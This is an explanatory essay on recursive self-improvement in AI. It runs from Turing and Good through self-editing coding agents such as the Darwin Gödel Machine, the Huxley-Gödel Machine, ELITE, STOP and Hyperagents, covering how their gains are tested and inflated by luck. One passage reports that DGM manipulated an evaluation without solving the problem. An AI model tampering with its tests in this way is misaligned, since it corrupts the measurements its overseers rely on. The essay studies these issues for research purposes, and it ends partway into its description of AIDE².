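# Recursive Self-Improvement of AI by Trial and Error, Chip Design and Manufacturing

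## The argument and its premises

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself, or builds a better successor, and the improved version then makes the next improvement. The simplest method is trial and error, in which a program alters copies of itself, tests them, keeps the best and starts again from there. People who study AI disagree about how far this can go. Some expect the rounds to get faster until AI has far surpassed human researchers, perhaps within a few years. Others expect each round to yield less than the one before, or expect progress to be held up by the need for chips, experiments and factories. Most of the disagreement is about a few separate claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest.

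### The parts that can change

A current AI system has four parts that a person or program could alter: the model, the harness, the training process and the chips. The model is a large mathematical function that turns an input such as text into an output, and the numbers inside it, called weights, determine its behaviour. The harness is the code around the model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and a search procedure. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes a model that runs once from an agent, which is the same model running in a loop with tools and memory. The training process consists of the data, code and settings that produce the weights. Both training and the finished system run on the chips.

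These parts differ greatly in how long a trial takes. A harness is mostly text and code, so an agent can edit it in seconds and run the new version at once. New weights require a training run, which may be short or very long. Testing a change to the training process requires training a new model, which can take months if the model is large. A new chip takes years. "AI improves itself" can describe any of these, but a loop that repeats every hour is very different from one that repeats every three years.

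An AI's weights and harness are files, which is the main reason to think that AI could improve in a way that people cannot. A computer can copy files exactly, run a thousand copies at once with only one change in each, and go back to the old version when a change turns out badly. Nobody can do this with a brain. A scientist who finds a better way of thinking can teach it to students, but only slowly and incompletely, and the students start with much the same brain that people had fifty thousand years ago.

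Copies of a program still need chips to run on, so a thousand of them cost about a thousand times as much as one. A program can also read every weight in its own model, but this doesn't reveal which ones to change. Trial and error gets around this second problem because it requires only a supply of alterations and a way to test them.

### Turing, Good and the seed AI

The idea is about as old as the computer. Turing (1950), the paper that introduced the imitation game, said that a machine could observe the results of its own behaviour and "modify its own programmes so as to achieve some purpose more effectively". Turing expected this to happen soon. The paper also sketches the trial-and-error method, in which an experimenter builds a simple "child machine", teaches it, sees how well it learns, then tries another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the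 hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. Replacing the experimenter with an automatic test gives something close to what AI researchers now build.

Turing also compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile. The disturbance dies away in a small pile but keeps growing in one above the critical size. Turing thought most minds were subcritical and asked whether a machine could be supercritical. If each idea prompts an average of 0.9 further ideas, one idea leads to an average of ten in all, counting itself, before the chain stops. At 1.1, the expected total has no limit.

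Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Turing, turned this into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and the outcome would be an "intelligence explosion". Before Good asked whether a machine could improve, John von Neumann had asked whether one could reproduce, as Turing Post's *What is Recursive Self-Improvement?* recounts. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes a passage in which Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and added the condition that it be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

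Good's forecast failed, but his argument does not depend on it. A bigger problem is that he starts with a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, then goes straight from "could design even better machines" to the explosion. The passage does not say how much better the new machines would be or how long they would take to arrive, and whether an explosion happens depends on both.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed an earlier starting point for self-improvement. Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2007) describes a "seed AI" that is "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". It need not begin as a genius, but it does need some intelligence before self-improvement becomes worthwhile. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky's writing of 2001 and 2007 with an important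 distinction: recursive self-improvement increases a system's capacity to improve, which is different from raising its performance at tasks. The history of the idea also includes Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite helps.

### Six premises

The argument for a loop that keeps going, and that reaches from software into hardware, has six premises.

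1. An AI system can propose changes to copies of itself.
2. Tests can tell which of the changed copies are better.
3. The better copies are also better at making improvements.
4. The gains do not shrink faster than ability grows.
5. The same holds for the design of chips.
6. The same holds for the manufacture of chips.

Even random edits would satisfy premise 1, although a system whose edits nearly always break something will waste most of its computing power.

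The argument depends much more on premise 2. Keeping the best copy helps only if the test ranks the copies in roughly the right order, and over many rounds a flawed test will favour copies that exploit the flaw. Chen and colleagues regard every improvement loop as a bet that some signal can stand in for human judgement. They rank the signals from the strongest, formal proof checkers, to the weakest, a model's opinion of its own work, and find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the signal is stronger. Running time is a good test for a loop that speeds up computer code, but a loop that aims at better research ideas has no test as good.

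Premise 3 is the one that people most often take for granted. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write a round of improvement as

X(k+1) = I(k)[ X(k); Φ(k) ]

where X is the thing under improvement, k counts the rounds, Φ is the feedback, and I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. Nothing in the formula makes I get better when X does. If X is a chess program, a stronger X has no effect on I at all. If X is a programming agent and I is the same agent at work on its own code, there is some reason to expect them to rise together, but it remains a thing to check. Liu and colleagues insist on this: a line of ever stronger agents can come out of an improver that never changes.

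Premise 4 depends on whether each new version's speed at working through ideas increases by more than the difficulty of finding good ones. If the new version works twice as fast as the old one, but the remaining good ideas are three times as hard to find, the next gain takes 1.5 times as long as the last. If the two numbers are reversed, it takes two-thirds as long. This is the same process as in Turing's pile, with improvements in place of ideas. If premise 4 fails, the AI still improves, and the improvement may still be large, but it peters out.

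Premises 5 and 6 bring in hardware, and with it two more loops:

- In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, code and data from which AI is made, on a fixed stock of chips.
- In the chip-technology loop, AI improves chip designs and processes, so that each chip does more useful work.
- In the chip-production loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips made, by building and running more factories.

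If one premise is false, part of the argument may still hold. No loop can run without a working test, but if AI turns out to be useless in chip factories, the software loop can still run up to whatever limit the existing chips impose. A premise can also hold in some cases and fail in others. A test can be reliable for one kind of task and worthless for another, and premise 4 could hold for five rounds and fail on the sixth.

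### Four things that go by one name

The essay *recursive self improvement is three different things* argues that people use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" too broadly, applying it to processes with different mechanisms, speeds and bottlenecks, and then carrying intuitions from one to another. Four terms distinguish these processes.

Retrying a task improves the answer but leaves the system unchanged. A model drafts, criticises and revises its answer, but the gain doesn't carry over to later tasks.

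Self-modification is a lasting change that a system makes to its own harness, weights or training process. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, contrast a closely related notion with ordinary optimisation. In ordinary optimisation a fixed procedure adjusts settings inside a space of designs D that stays the same, so D(t+1) = D(t). In what they call recursive self-design, the system that does the searching and acting changes as well:

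S(t+1) = Ψ[ S(t), R(t), C(t) ]

Here S is the current design of the agent, R is the feedback from tests, C is a set of constraints such as human oversight, and Ψ is the process that turns one design into the next. By this standard, a higher retry count is weak evidence, while a new editing tool or a new way of summarising a long history is stronger evidence because it changes how the agent works. The agent does not need to change its weights.

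Recursive self-improvement is self-modification in which the improved version makes the next improvement, and the system's ability to improve itself also gets better. Chen and colleagues reserve the term "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that also change the criteria by which they judge improvement. They report that nearly all of the papers in their survey study something more bounded.

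An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that accelerates and quickly carries AI far past human ability. It requires premise 4 as well as the first three. Liu and colleagues treat it as a separate, open question, because a few generations of better improvers do not show that improvement will accelerate, and a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily mean the next will take less time.

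A model that thinks longer about a question is clearly retrying, because this leaves no lasting change in the system, whether or not the answer improves. Many models give better answers when they spend more computing power on a question, and Chen and colleagues cite work by Snell and others in which extra revision and search beat spending the same computing power on a larger model. They also cite a result by Huang and others that, without outside feedback, models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. If the system saves its best answers and trains on them, the process becomes self-modification, because the weights change.

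An engineer who uses AI to write training code is a harder case, and a very common one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company moved from writing code by hand, to copying snippets from a chatbot, to using agents that edit whole files. By May 2026, its model Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company merged. The change to the training process lasts, but the engineer chose the goal and accepted the code, so it is unclear whether the engineer or the AI made the change.

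*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) has a workable test, which is whether what changed includes any part of the system that runs the loop: its weights, harness, memory or improver. Code that trains a weather model fails the test, since the weather model will never write training code. Code that trains the next version of the engineer's own assistant passes, because the engineer and the assistant together form a system that modifies itself. By the definition above, this is recursive self-improvement to the extent that the new assistant makes the pair better at the next round. The 80% figure does not settle that, because it measures code and not how much faster the next model arrives.

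The last case is an agent that rewrites its own search procedure, the rule by which it picks what to try next. If the new rule stays in place, this is self-modification. It is recursive self-improvement only if the next round also runs on the new rule and the new rule finds better changes than the old one would have found from the same starting point with the same budget. A higher score on the agent's ordinary tasks does not show that either condition holds.

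### Does the loop need a self?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published by Tech Policy Press in November, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is. The answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, and Salvaggio thinks that enthusiasts draw it carelessly. Something has to generate the signal that steers each improvement and change that signal when it stops being useful. Running many agents on the same trained model does not add much variety, and Salvaggio compares such agents, when left to themselves, to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the human researchers graded the results. The agents could build the scaffolding, but they did not adjust when an approach had plainly failed.

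A blunter version of the argument is that what people call self-improving AI is a company with staff, a budget and rented servers that uses software tools. On this view, no machine involved has a self to improve, any more than a shipyard does.

That description may well be accurate, but it does not undermine the growth argument. Wherever the six premises mention a self, a company could fit the description. Growth depends on a closed loop, in which the output of one round makes the next round more productive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues explicitly that recursive improvement does not imply one AI rewriting itself, because the loop can pass through AI agents, people, automatic evaluators and computing infrastructure. A company can therefore be such a loop. The same work also cautions that AI doing a growing share of the research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained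 loop.

The reply doesn't answer Salvaggio's worry about signals, because that worry is a doubt about premise 2. Part of the trouble is that "closed" has two meanings. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) distinguishes a loop that runs without human labour from one that runs without outside correction. In the second kind, the training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from the same family of models, with no independent check. Growth requires only that each round feed the next, whereas the howl in the loudspeaker comes from the lack of outside correction. The objection is therefore strong where models mostly grade models, as with research taste, and much weaker where a program can be run to see whether it passes its tests and is faster.

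The "self" in self-improvement does affect speed. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, reserves the term for a system that can see into its own workings, change them directly and get quick feedback. Such a system might find that its working memory is too small and enlarge it. An AI doing research on a black box, even a copy of itself, may identify the same fault without knowing how to fix it. It has to use trial and error, and each attempt at new weights requires another training run. The weights of present models are black boxes in this sense, but an agent can read its own harness line by line, edit it and run the result the same afternoon.

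## Testing changes on copies: agents that rewrite their own code

An agent that can edit its own harness has to tell good edits from bad ones. The strictest method is mathematical proof, used by the Gödel machine that Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003). Working systems test edits by experiment instead, which causes most of their weaknesses.

### Proof before every change

A Gödel machine starts with ordinary code for dealing with the world, plus a program that searches for proofs. Its designer supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the starting code, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function. Typically the utility u at time t is the total reward r that the machine can expect from then until the end of its life at time T:

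u(t) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

A Gödel machine's searcher works through pairs of a replacement program and a proof about it. The machine switches to a replacement only when a proof shows that switching now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code as it is includes continuing to search, so the proof must also show that switching now is better than looking for something better. The machine therefore can't get stuck by accepting a small gain that rules out a larger one, at least according to its axioms.

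Schmidhuber also described the machine's limits. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so the machine has to skip some rewrites that would help. Because its time and memory are finite, it also has to skip every rewrite whose proof takes too long to find.

For an agent built on a language model, the axioms are the bigger obstacle. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tool for running tests, though it seems obviously useful to a programming agent, may confuse the agent if the tool was designed for a different setup. A proof that the tool helps would need axioms about how a model with billions of weights will respond to it, on tasks that nobody has written yet. No one knows how to write those axioms. It is much easier to add the tool to a copy of the agent and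 see how the copy performs.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) does this with a programming agent that edits its own code. The starting agent was deliberately bare. It consisted of a model with fixed weights, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. The system then ran for 80 rounds, and each round produced one new agent:

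1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the test tasks and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent receives this proposal as an ordinary programming task, with its own code as the code to change. The result is a child.
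4. The child attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it attempts 50 more. In the runs on one of the two benchmarks, SWE-bench, a child that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked in the archive's top two went on to a total of 200.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It doesn't have to beat its parent.

The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The gains came from sensible, fairly mundane changes. DGM gave itself an editing tool that could view a range of lines and replace a single string. It also began to make several attempts at a task, have a model choose the best, and take earlier attempts into account when making new ones. Because retrying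 is now built into the harness, part of the gain comes from using more computing power on each task.

The best agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the top open-source agent whose score the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. On Polyglot, it far surpassed Aider, an agent whose developers had been testing it on that benchmark for over a year.

Zhang and Hu's team ran two comparisons to find out which parts of the method mattered. In one, the original agent made all the edits, however good its descendants became. Scores rose early and then flattened out. The other had no archive, and each round edited the latest version that still worked, so a bad edit became the starting point for everything after it. Both setups did worse than the full system on both benchmarks. Such comparisons are slow and expensive to repeat, since a single run on SWE-bench took two weeks and, according to the news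 site The Decoder, about $22,000 in model fees.

The improved harness also worked with models that were not used in the search. With o3-mini, the starting agent scored 23.0% on 200 SWE-bench tasks and the best agent scored 33.0%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 19.0% and 59.5%. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's score. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was weaker, raising the score from 20.0% to 24.5%. An agent that had evolved only on Python tasks also did well in other languages, which it would not have done if it had merely memorised its test tasks.

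The archive matters because a weaker agent can lead to a better one. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A loop that kept only improvements would have deleted both and lost all their descendants. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which took part in the work, reports that several weak ancestors were instrumental in later breakthroughs. For example, a finer editing tool may lower the score at first because the agent's instructions still describe the old tool, and raise it only after a second edit makes the tool and instructions match. A low score can also be due to chance.

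### Judging a version by its descendants

If weak agents can have strong descendants, an agent's own score may be the wrong basis for choosing a parent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, measured how well various scores predicted the success of a version's later descendants. The scores that DGM and one other system used to choose parents had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with that success. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) instead pools the test results of a version and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade:

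value of a version = passes in its clade / (passes + failures in its clade)

Suppose version A passes 30 of 60 tasks and its two children pass 27 and 24, while version B passes 24 and its children pass 36 and 39. A's own score is higher, at 50% to B's 40%. Counting the children, A's clade has 81 passes out of 180, or 45%, and B's has 99, or 55%. HGM would therefore be more likely to edit B. It chooses by a random draw weighted towards higher pass rates, so that a clade with few results still gets a chance. Clade pass rates correlated with later success at 0.63 and 0.78 on the two benchmarks.

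HGM also assigns tests one task at a time, so it can switch to a more promising agent when one keeps failing. DGM gives each new agent a whole batch, even if it fails the first nine tasks in a row. On SWE-bench, HGM's best agent scored 56.67%, while neither of the earlier systems exceeded 53.33%. HGM used 2.38 times less processor time. That saving is more convincing than the higher score, because a three-point lead could be luck even on a test of several hundred tasks.

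Wang and colleagues define a clade's true value as the expected score of the best agent it will eventually produce. They prove that a system with access to this value would accept the same changes as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that each self-edit uses one unit of a fixed budget. HGM only estimates the true value from a limited number of tests.

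### Selection by luck

Any loop that keeps the version with the highest score will favour versions that were lucky. Suppose a loop makes 100 variants that are all equally good, each with a 50% chance of solving any task, and scores each of them on 100 tasks. The standard error of a score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 points, so about two-thirds of the variants will score between 45% and 55%. But the loop looks at the best one, and the best of 100 random draws lies on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean. It will therefore appear to score about 62%, and the loop will record a gain of 12 points from edits that did nothing.

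A held-out test corrects this. If the winner attempts 100 new tasks, its expected score is 50%, because luck on the old tasks doesn't carry over to the new ones. This works only if the new tasks play no part in choosing the winner. If someone uses the second set of scores to pick among ten finalists, luck inflates the winner's score again, though by less, and the winner must be tested on a third set.

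Real variants are not all equally good, so a winner's lead is usually part skill and part luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the size of each part. In the simplest case, where the errors in the scores are independent, a winner's gain is overstated on average by

κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

where e is the standard error of a score, s is the spread in the variants' true quality, and κ depends on the number of variants (about 1.03 for 4 and 2.5 for 100). With s = 0 and e = 5 points, this gives the 12 points of the example. If the true spread is 3 points, the winner will lead the average variant by about 15 points, of which 11 are luck and 4 are real. So the loop is right to choose the winner. It makes progress, but far less than its own records suggest.

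Hu and Tang tested this on small models that rewrote their own instructions over 20 rounds, with four candidates a round. The loop chose between candidates using the same small set of test items in every round, and Hu and Tang then scored the result on 600 held-out items. The final score on the small set overstated true accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Lucky scores were most misleading when there was little left to improve. When a newer model started from an instruction that was already good, scores in the 16-item loops rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two kinds of task, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

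Stricter rules for accepting a change did not produce better results over whole runs. An audit that scored the first and last versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported results, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. These experiments tested instructions for sorting questions and solving school mathematics problems, not programming agents. The same statistical problem applies to programming agents, though the size of the effects may differ.

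Luck is unlikely to explain all of DGM's 30-point gain on SWE-bench. If 80 equally good agents each attempted 200 tasks, luck would inflate the best score by less than 9 points. The Polyglot run does show some luck or overfitting. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, but the same agent scored 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both, so the 50 tasks were no easier to begin with. Roughly a third of the apparent gain therefore disappeared on the full benchmark.

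### Gains that do not carry over

Even a gain that isn't due to luck can be misleading, because a version can get better at a benchmark by adapting to its quirks, for instance by adding a rule about the layout of one project's files. If new tasks from the same benchmark share those quirks, a held-out test will confirm the gain even though it doesn't carry over to other benchmarks or real work. In extreme cases, a version tampers with the test itself. The Decoder describes a case in which DGM manipulated an evaluation without solving the problem.

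*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026), short for regularized recursive self-improvement, tries to prevent this with a set of restraints on the loop. Regularization usually means stopping a system from fitting its training examples too closely. Before any test, a model acting as critic reads each proposed edit and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other logic specific to the benchmark, so the loop cannot later select that edit for its inflated score. The number of changes allowed in one edit also shrinks over the run, which makes it easier to identify the effect of each change.

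The experimenters first score the unchanged harness several times to measure how much its result varies by chance. After a candidate is tested, its score must not fall below the best so far by more than that amount. A candidate that uses more computing power must show a larger gain. The loop also marks for deletion any component that has stopped contributing.

In the main comparison, each loop improved a harness on 120 legal tasks, and the harness was then tested on three benchmarks of other office work. RRSI had the smallest gain on the legal tasks, from 89.4 to 90.5, but the largest on the unfamiliar benchmarks, where its average rose from 39.7 to 43.6. Without the restraints, the same loop reached 92.8 on the legal tasks but only 40.3 on the unfamiliar benchmarks, and it used over 50% more tokens. (A token is a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes.) Two of the four rival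 methods made the harness worse on the unfamiliar benchmarks than it had been at the start.

The methods scored nearly the same on forty more legal tasks held out from the same benchmark. RRSI scored 89.2, as did Meta-Harness, the rival with the highest practice score. The difference appeared only on other kinds of work. An improvement loop therefore needs to be tested on a different kind of task from those it practices on, which is harder to arrange than testing it on more tasks of the same kind.

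### What checking costs

All this testing takes time and money. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, asked whether a self-improvement loop could skip most of it. In their system, ELITE, an agent proposes seven improvements to its own code and builds each one separately from the same parent. Simple checks remove any variant that does not compile, load or keep to the required interface. The model then reads the remaining variants' code, decides which new mechanisms are compatible, and writes those into a single new agent. No variant attempts a benchmark task until the run is over.

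Every system in the comparison below used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its model and started from the same agent. SWE-bench Pro is a harder variant of SWE-bench, and SWE-bench Verified is the version that DGM originally used.

| | Starting agent | DGM | HGM | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
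| Duration of run | – | 43.15 hours | 15.66 hours | 4.90 hours |
| Cost of run | – | $45 | $30 | $8 |

DGM and HGM chose their versions by results on the same 60 Pro tasks that supplied the final score, and ELITE never used them, so ELITE's small deficit in the first row is not a fair measure of quality. On the other two benchmarks, ELITE improved and the systems that selected by score hardly did. The original DGM experiments showed good transfer, so the result may depend on the model. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, the improvements from DGM and HGM did transfer to SWE-bench Verified, with gains of 6 points each, compared with 8.7 for ELITE. These figures all come from one to three runs on subsets of the benchmarks.

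ELITE is only an apparent counterexample to premise 2, which requires tests that can pick out the better copies. Premise 1 held so strongly that premise 2 mattered little. When Ren and colleagues later scored the seven variants from the first successful round of one run, six of them solved between 76.7% and 83.3% of the Pro tasks, compared with 60.0% for the starting agent. The seventh was broken and solved 3.3%. If nearly every edit helps, almost any choice will do, as long as something catches the broken variants. Without the simple checks, ELITE's average score on the Pro tasks fell to 59.4%, no better than the starting agent's.

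In most of Hu and Tang's experiments, though, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first were better than the version they would have replaced. A loop that accepted such edits without scoring them would get steadily worse. Even ELITE got worse after two of the five updates it accepted in that run, and it had no way to detect this.

Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured how many tokens agents use to check changes to themselves. They gave agents a stream of programming and terminal tasks and counted the tokens used to improve the agent separately from those used to do the tasks. They call the tokens used for improvement the "RSI Tax", after recursive self-improvement. For three methods that test their own changes, including RRSI, improvement used between 1.1 and 3.9 times as many tokens as the tasks did. Checking accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of the improvement tokens. For RRSI,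 this works out to about 61% of all tokens.

A much simpler method matched or beat the accuracy of the other three methods in every setting, using 65.6% to 71.0% fewer tokens on average. After every four tasks, the model revised a short note of lessons from its recent failures, with no test of whether the note helped.

The experiment disadvantaged the elaborate methods in two ways. Two of them, Meta-Harness and EvoSkill, tested each candidate on only two or four recent tasks. A score from four tasks has a standard error of up to 25 points, so much of the checking gave almost no information. The streams were also short. Agents on the programming tasks had to start afresh after every 15, which left little time for an improvement to make up for the effort of finding it. A company that runs the same agent on millions of tasks could justify far more checking. Zhang, Li and Wang did not test DGM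 or HGM, but the ELITE comparison suggests a similar pattern. DGM used about 2.9 billion tokens for some 25 attempted self-edits, while ELITE used 80 million for about 80.

Smaller improvements also take more tasks to verify. If two agents each solve about half their tasks, showing a difference of at least two standard errors takes about 200 tasks per agent when the true gap is 10 points and about 20,000 when it is 1 point. Running both agents on the same tasks lowers these numbers because much of the random variation cancels out, but a gap one-tenth the size still needs a hundred times as many tasks. Early improvements, such as an agent's first decent editing tool, are therefore the easiest to verify. A mature agent that improves by a fraction of a point at a time needs a much larger supply of reliable tests.

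Even reliable tests of task performance do not establish premise 3. Zhang and Hu's team assumed that in DGM a better programmer is also a better improver. But *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that DGM's procedure for generating the instructions for each self-edit is handcrafted and fixed, so DGM cannot improve it even as it becomes a better programmer. The agent also has no control over the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

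## Whether a better version is a better improver

Premise 3, that the better copies are also better at making improvements, separates recursion from ordinary optimisation.

### Two kinds of gain

A task gain is an increase in how well a system does its work, such as fixing bugs. An improver gain is an increase in how much a system can improve another system, or a copy of itself, on a given budget. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* makes the second idea precise. Let gain(s, I) be the gain that an improver I can be expected to produce when it starts from system s with a fixed budget. A later improver I′ is better than I at that starting point if

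gain(s, I′) > gain(s, I)

To compare two improvers, both must start from the same system s. An ordinary run never allows this comparison, because the system and the improver change together. Suppose any improver, good or bad, would add 0.1 to system A and 0.8 to system B. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the second gain will be eight times as large even if the later improver is no better. Conversely, a much better improver may add very little to a system that is already near the maximum score. Repeating the run doesn't help if each run pairs systems and improvers in the same way.

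A swap test checks whether a later version is a better improver than an earlier one. The experimenter gives each version an identical copy of one starting system and the same budget, then tests the systems they produce on tasks that were not used in the search.

The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments relied on coding scores instead, because an agent modifies itself by writing code. This is partly justified, since an agent that cannot edit files reliably cannot edit itself reliably either. But a benchmark task comes with a description of what is wrong. An agent improving itself has to work out from its own logs why it fails and which of many possible changes would help, and its coding score measures those skills only indirectly. The link between task performance and self-improvement is even weaker outside programming. *Hyperagents* gives the example of an agent that gets better at writing poetry,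 which is no reason to expect it to get better at editing its own code.

*Agent Plasticity* (2026) similarly reports that, among agents that save reusable files for later copies of themselves, the agent that performed best in the end was not necessarily the one that improved most from a given amount of experience. Agents that improved little often failed to reuse relevant files, which is a different weakness from being bad at the task.

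### STOP: an improver applied to itself

An early experiment with language models measured improvers directly. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program that takes another program and a scoring function, asks a model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since this improver is itself a program, it can also take itself as input. Round t is

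I(t) = I(t−1)[ û, I(t−1), L ]

where L is the language model and û is the score for improvers. An improver's û is the average score of the solutions it produces when it works on a set of ordinary tasks. It therefore gets credit for making other programs better.

The main task was a puzzle in which a program must learn a hidden rule about strings of ten bits from examples, some of them mislabelled. With GPT-4 as the model, the average score on new instances of the puzzle rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. Zelikman's team then tried one of the better improvers on five other problems, and it beat the original improver on all five. It scored 75.1% against the original's 21.2% on a set of logic problems, but only 22.1% against 20.6% on an assignment problem. Both improvers began from the same initial solutions, so this was a swap test. Many of the strategies that GPT-4 proposed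 were versions of well-known search methods, such as keeping several of the best attempts instead of one.

With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, average performance fell. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 produced a gain of 3% or more. Some of its methods, such as replacing random strings in the code, did little harm to a short puzzle solution but broke the longer improver. The loop could also settle on an improver that returned its input unchanged, which ended all progress. This fits Yudkowsky's point that a seed AI needs some intelligence to begin with.

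Even the GPT-4 result does not show that the improver got better at improving itself, because û measures only how well it does on ordinary tasks. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver can get better at those tasks without getting better at improving itself. They did not call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the model itself never changed.

### Hyperagents: rewriting the procedure that proposes changes

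STOP's improver was about a page of code. *Hyperagents*, by a team that includes Jenny Zhang and another designer of the Darwin Gödel Machine, extends the idea to whole agents. A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which reads the code and past results and decides what to change. Both are parts of one editable program, so the meta agent can also rewrite itself, whereas its counterpart in the Darwin Gödel Machine is fixed.

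In the main experiment, hyperagents worked for 100 rounds on two jobs at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. On held-out tests, the median score over five runs rose from 0 to 0.710 for papers and from 0.060 to 0.372 for robots. When the experimenters kept the original meta agent throughout, the final scores were only 0 for papers and 0.213 for robots.

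*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this kind of control, in which the search continues with a frozen improver, because it separates the effect of better searching from that of more searching. It is still not a swap test, because the two runs soon have different agents to work on. The comparison shows that letting the improver change gives better results over a whole run, but not that the later improver would do better than the earlier one from the same start.

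A further experiment does test that. Zhang's team took hyperagents that had evolved on papers and robots and gave them a new job, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They kept each meta agent fixed, let it make 50 rounds of changes to a task agent, and measured how much the test score rose. They also tried each half of the evolved hyperagent separately:

| Task agent at the start | Meta agent | Median gain | 95% interval |
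|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 | 0 to 0.130 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.100 | 0 to 0.560 |
| Original | Evolved | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The first and third rows form a swap test, and the evolved improver wins by a wide margin. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, which covers papers available by 17 October 2026, did not count *Hyperagents* as having a valid swap test because its transfer experiment moved both halves together. The 3 November version of *Hyperagents* separates them.

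The evolved meta agents had built tools to track their work. One tool recorded scores across generations and calculated whether they were rising. Another stored written notes, including one that generation 55 judged papers most accurately but too harshly, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next step should combine the two. These methods are useful for almost any job, which would explain why they carried over to grading mathematics.

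The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The original task agent scored zero at grading because it did not give its answers in the required format. An improver that fixes the format may gain most of the 0.62 at once. The wide interval in the second row would make sense if some runs fixed the format and others never did. A meta agent that consults its notes may also use more tokens in each round, so equal numbers of rounds do not guarantee equal token use.

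The advantage nearly disappeared in a longer test. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep changing, those that started from evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. The agents that started from scratch may have caught up by rewriting themselves, or both groups may have been close to the model's best possible score. *Hyperagents* does not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. The models, the types of task, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents all stayed fixed.

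### AIDE²: improving an agent that does AI research

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used tasks much closer to improving AI than predicting the fate of papers is. Their system, AIDE², was built at the company Weco AI and has two loops.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a measurable goal, such as a more accurate model. It makes changes, sees a public score for each, and continues until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, which covers both its model fees and the cost of running its solutions. It then submits one solution, which the system scores on private data.

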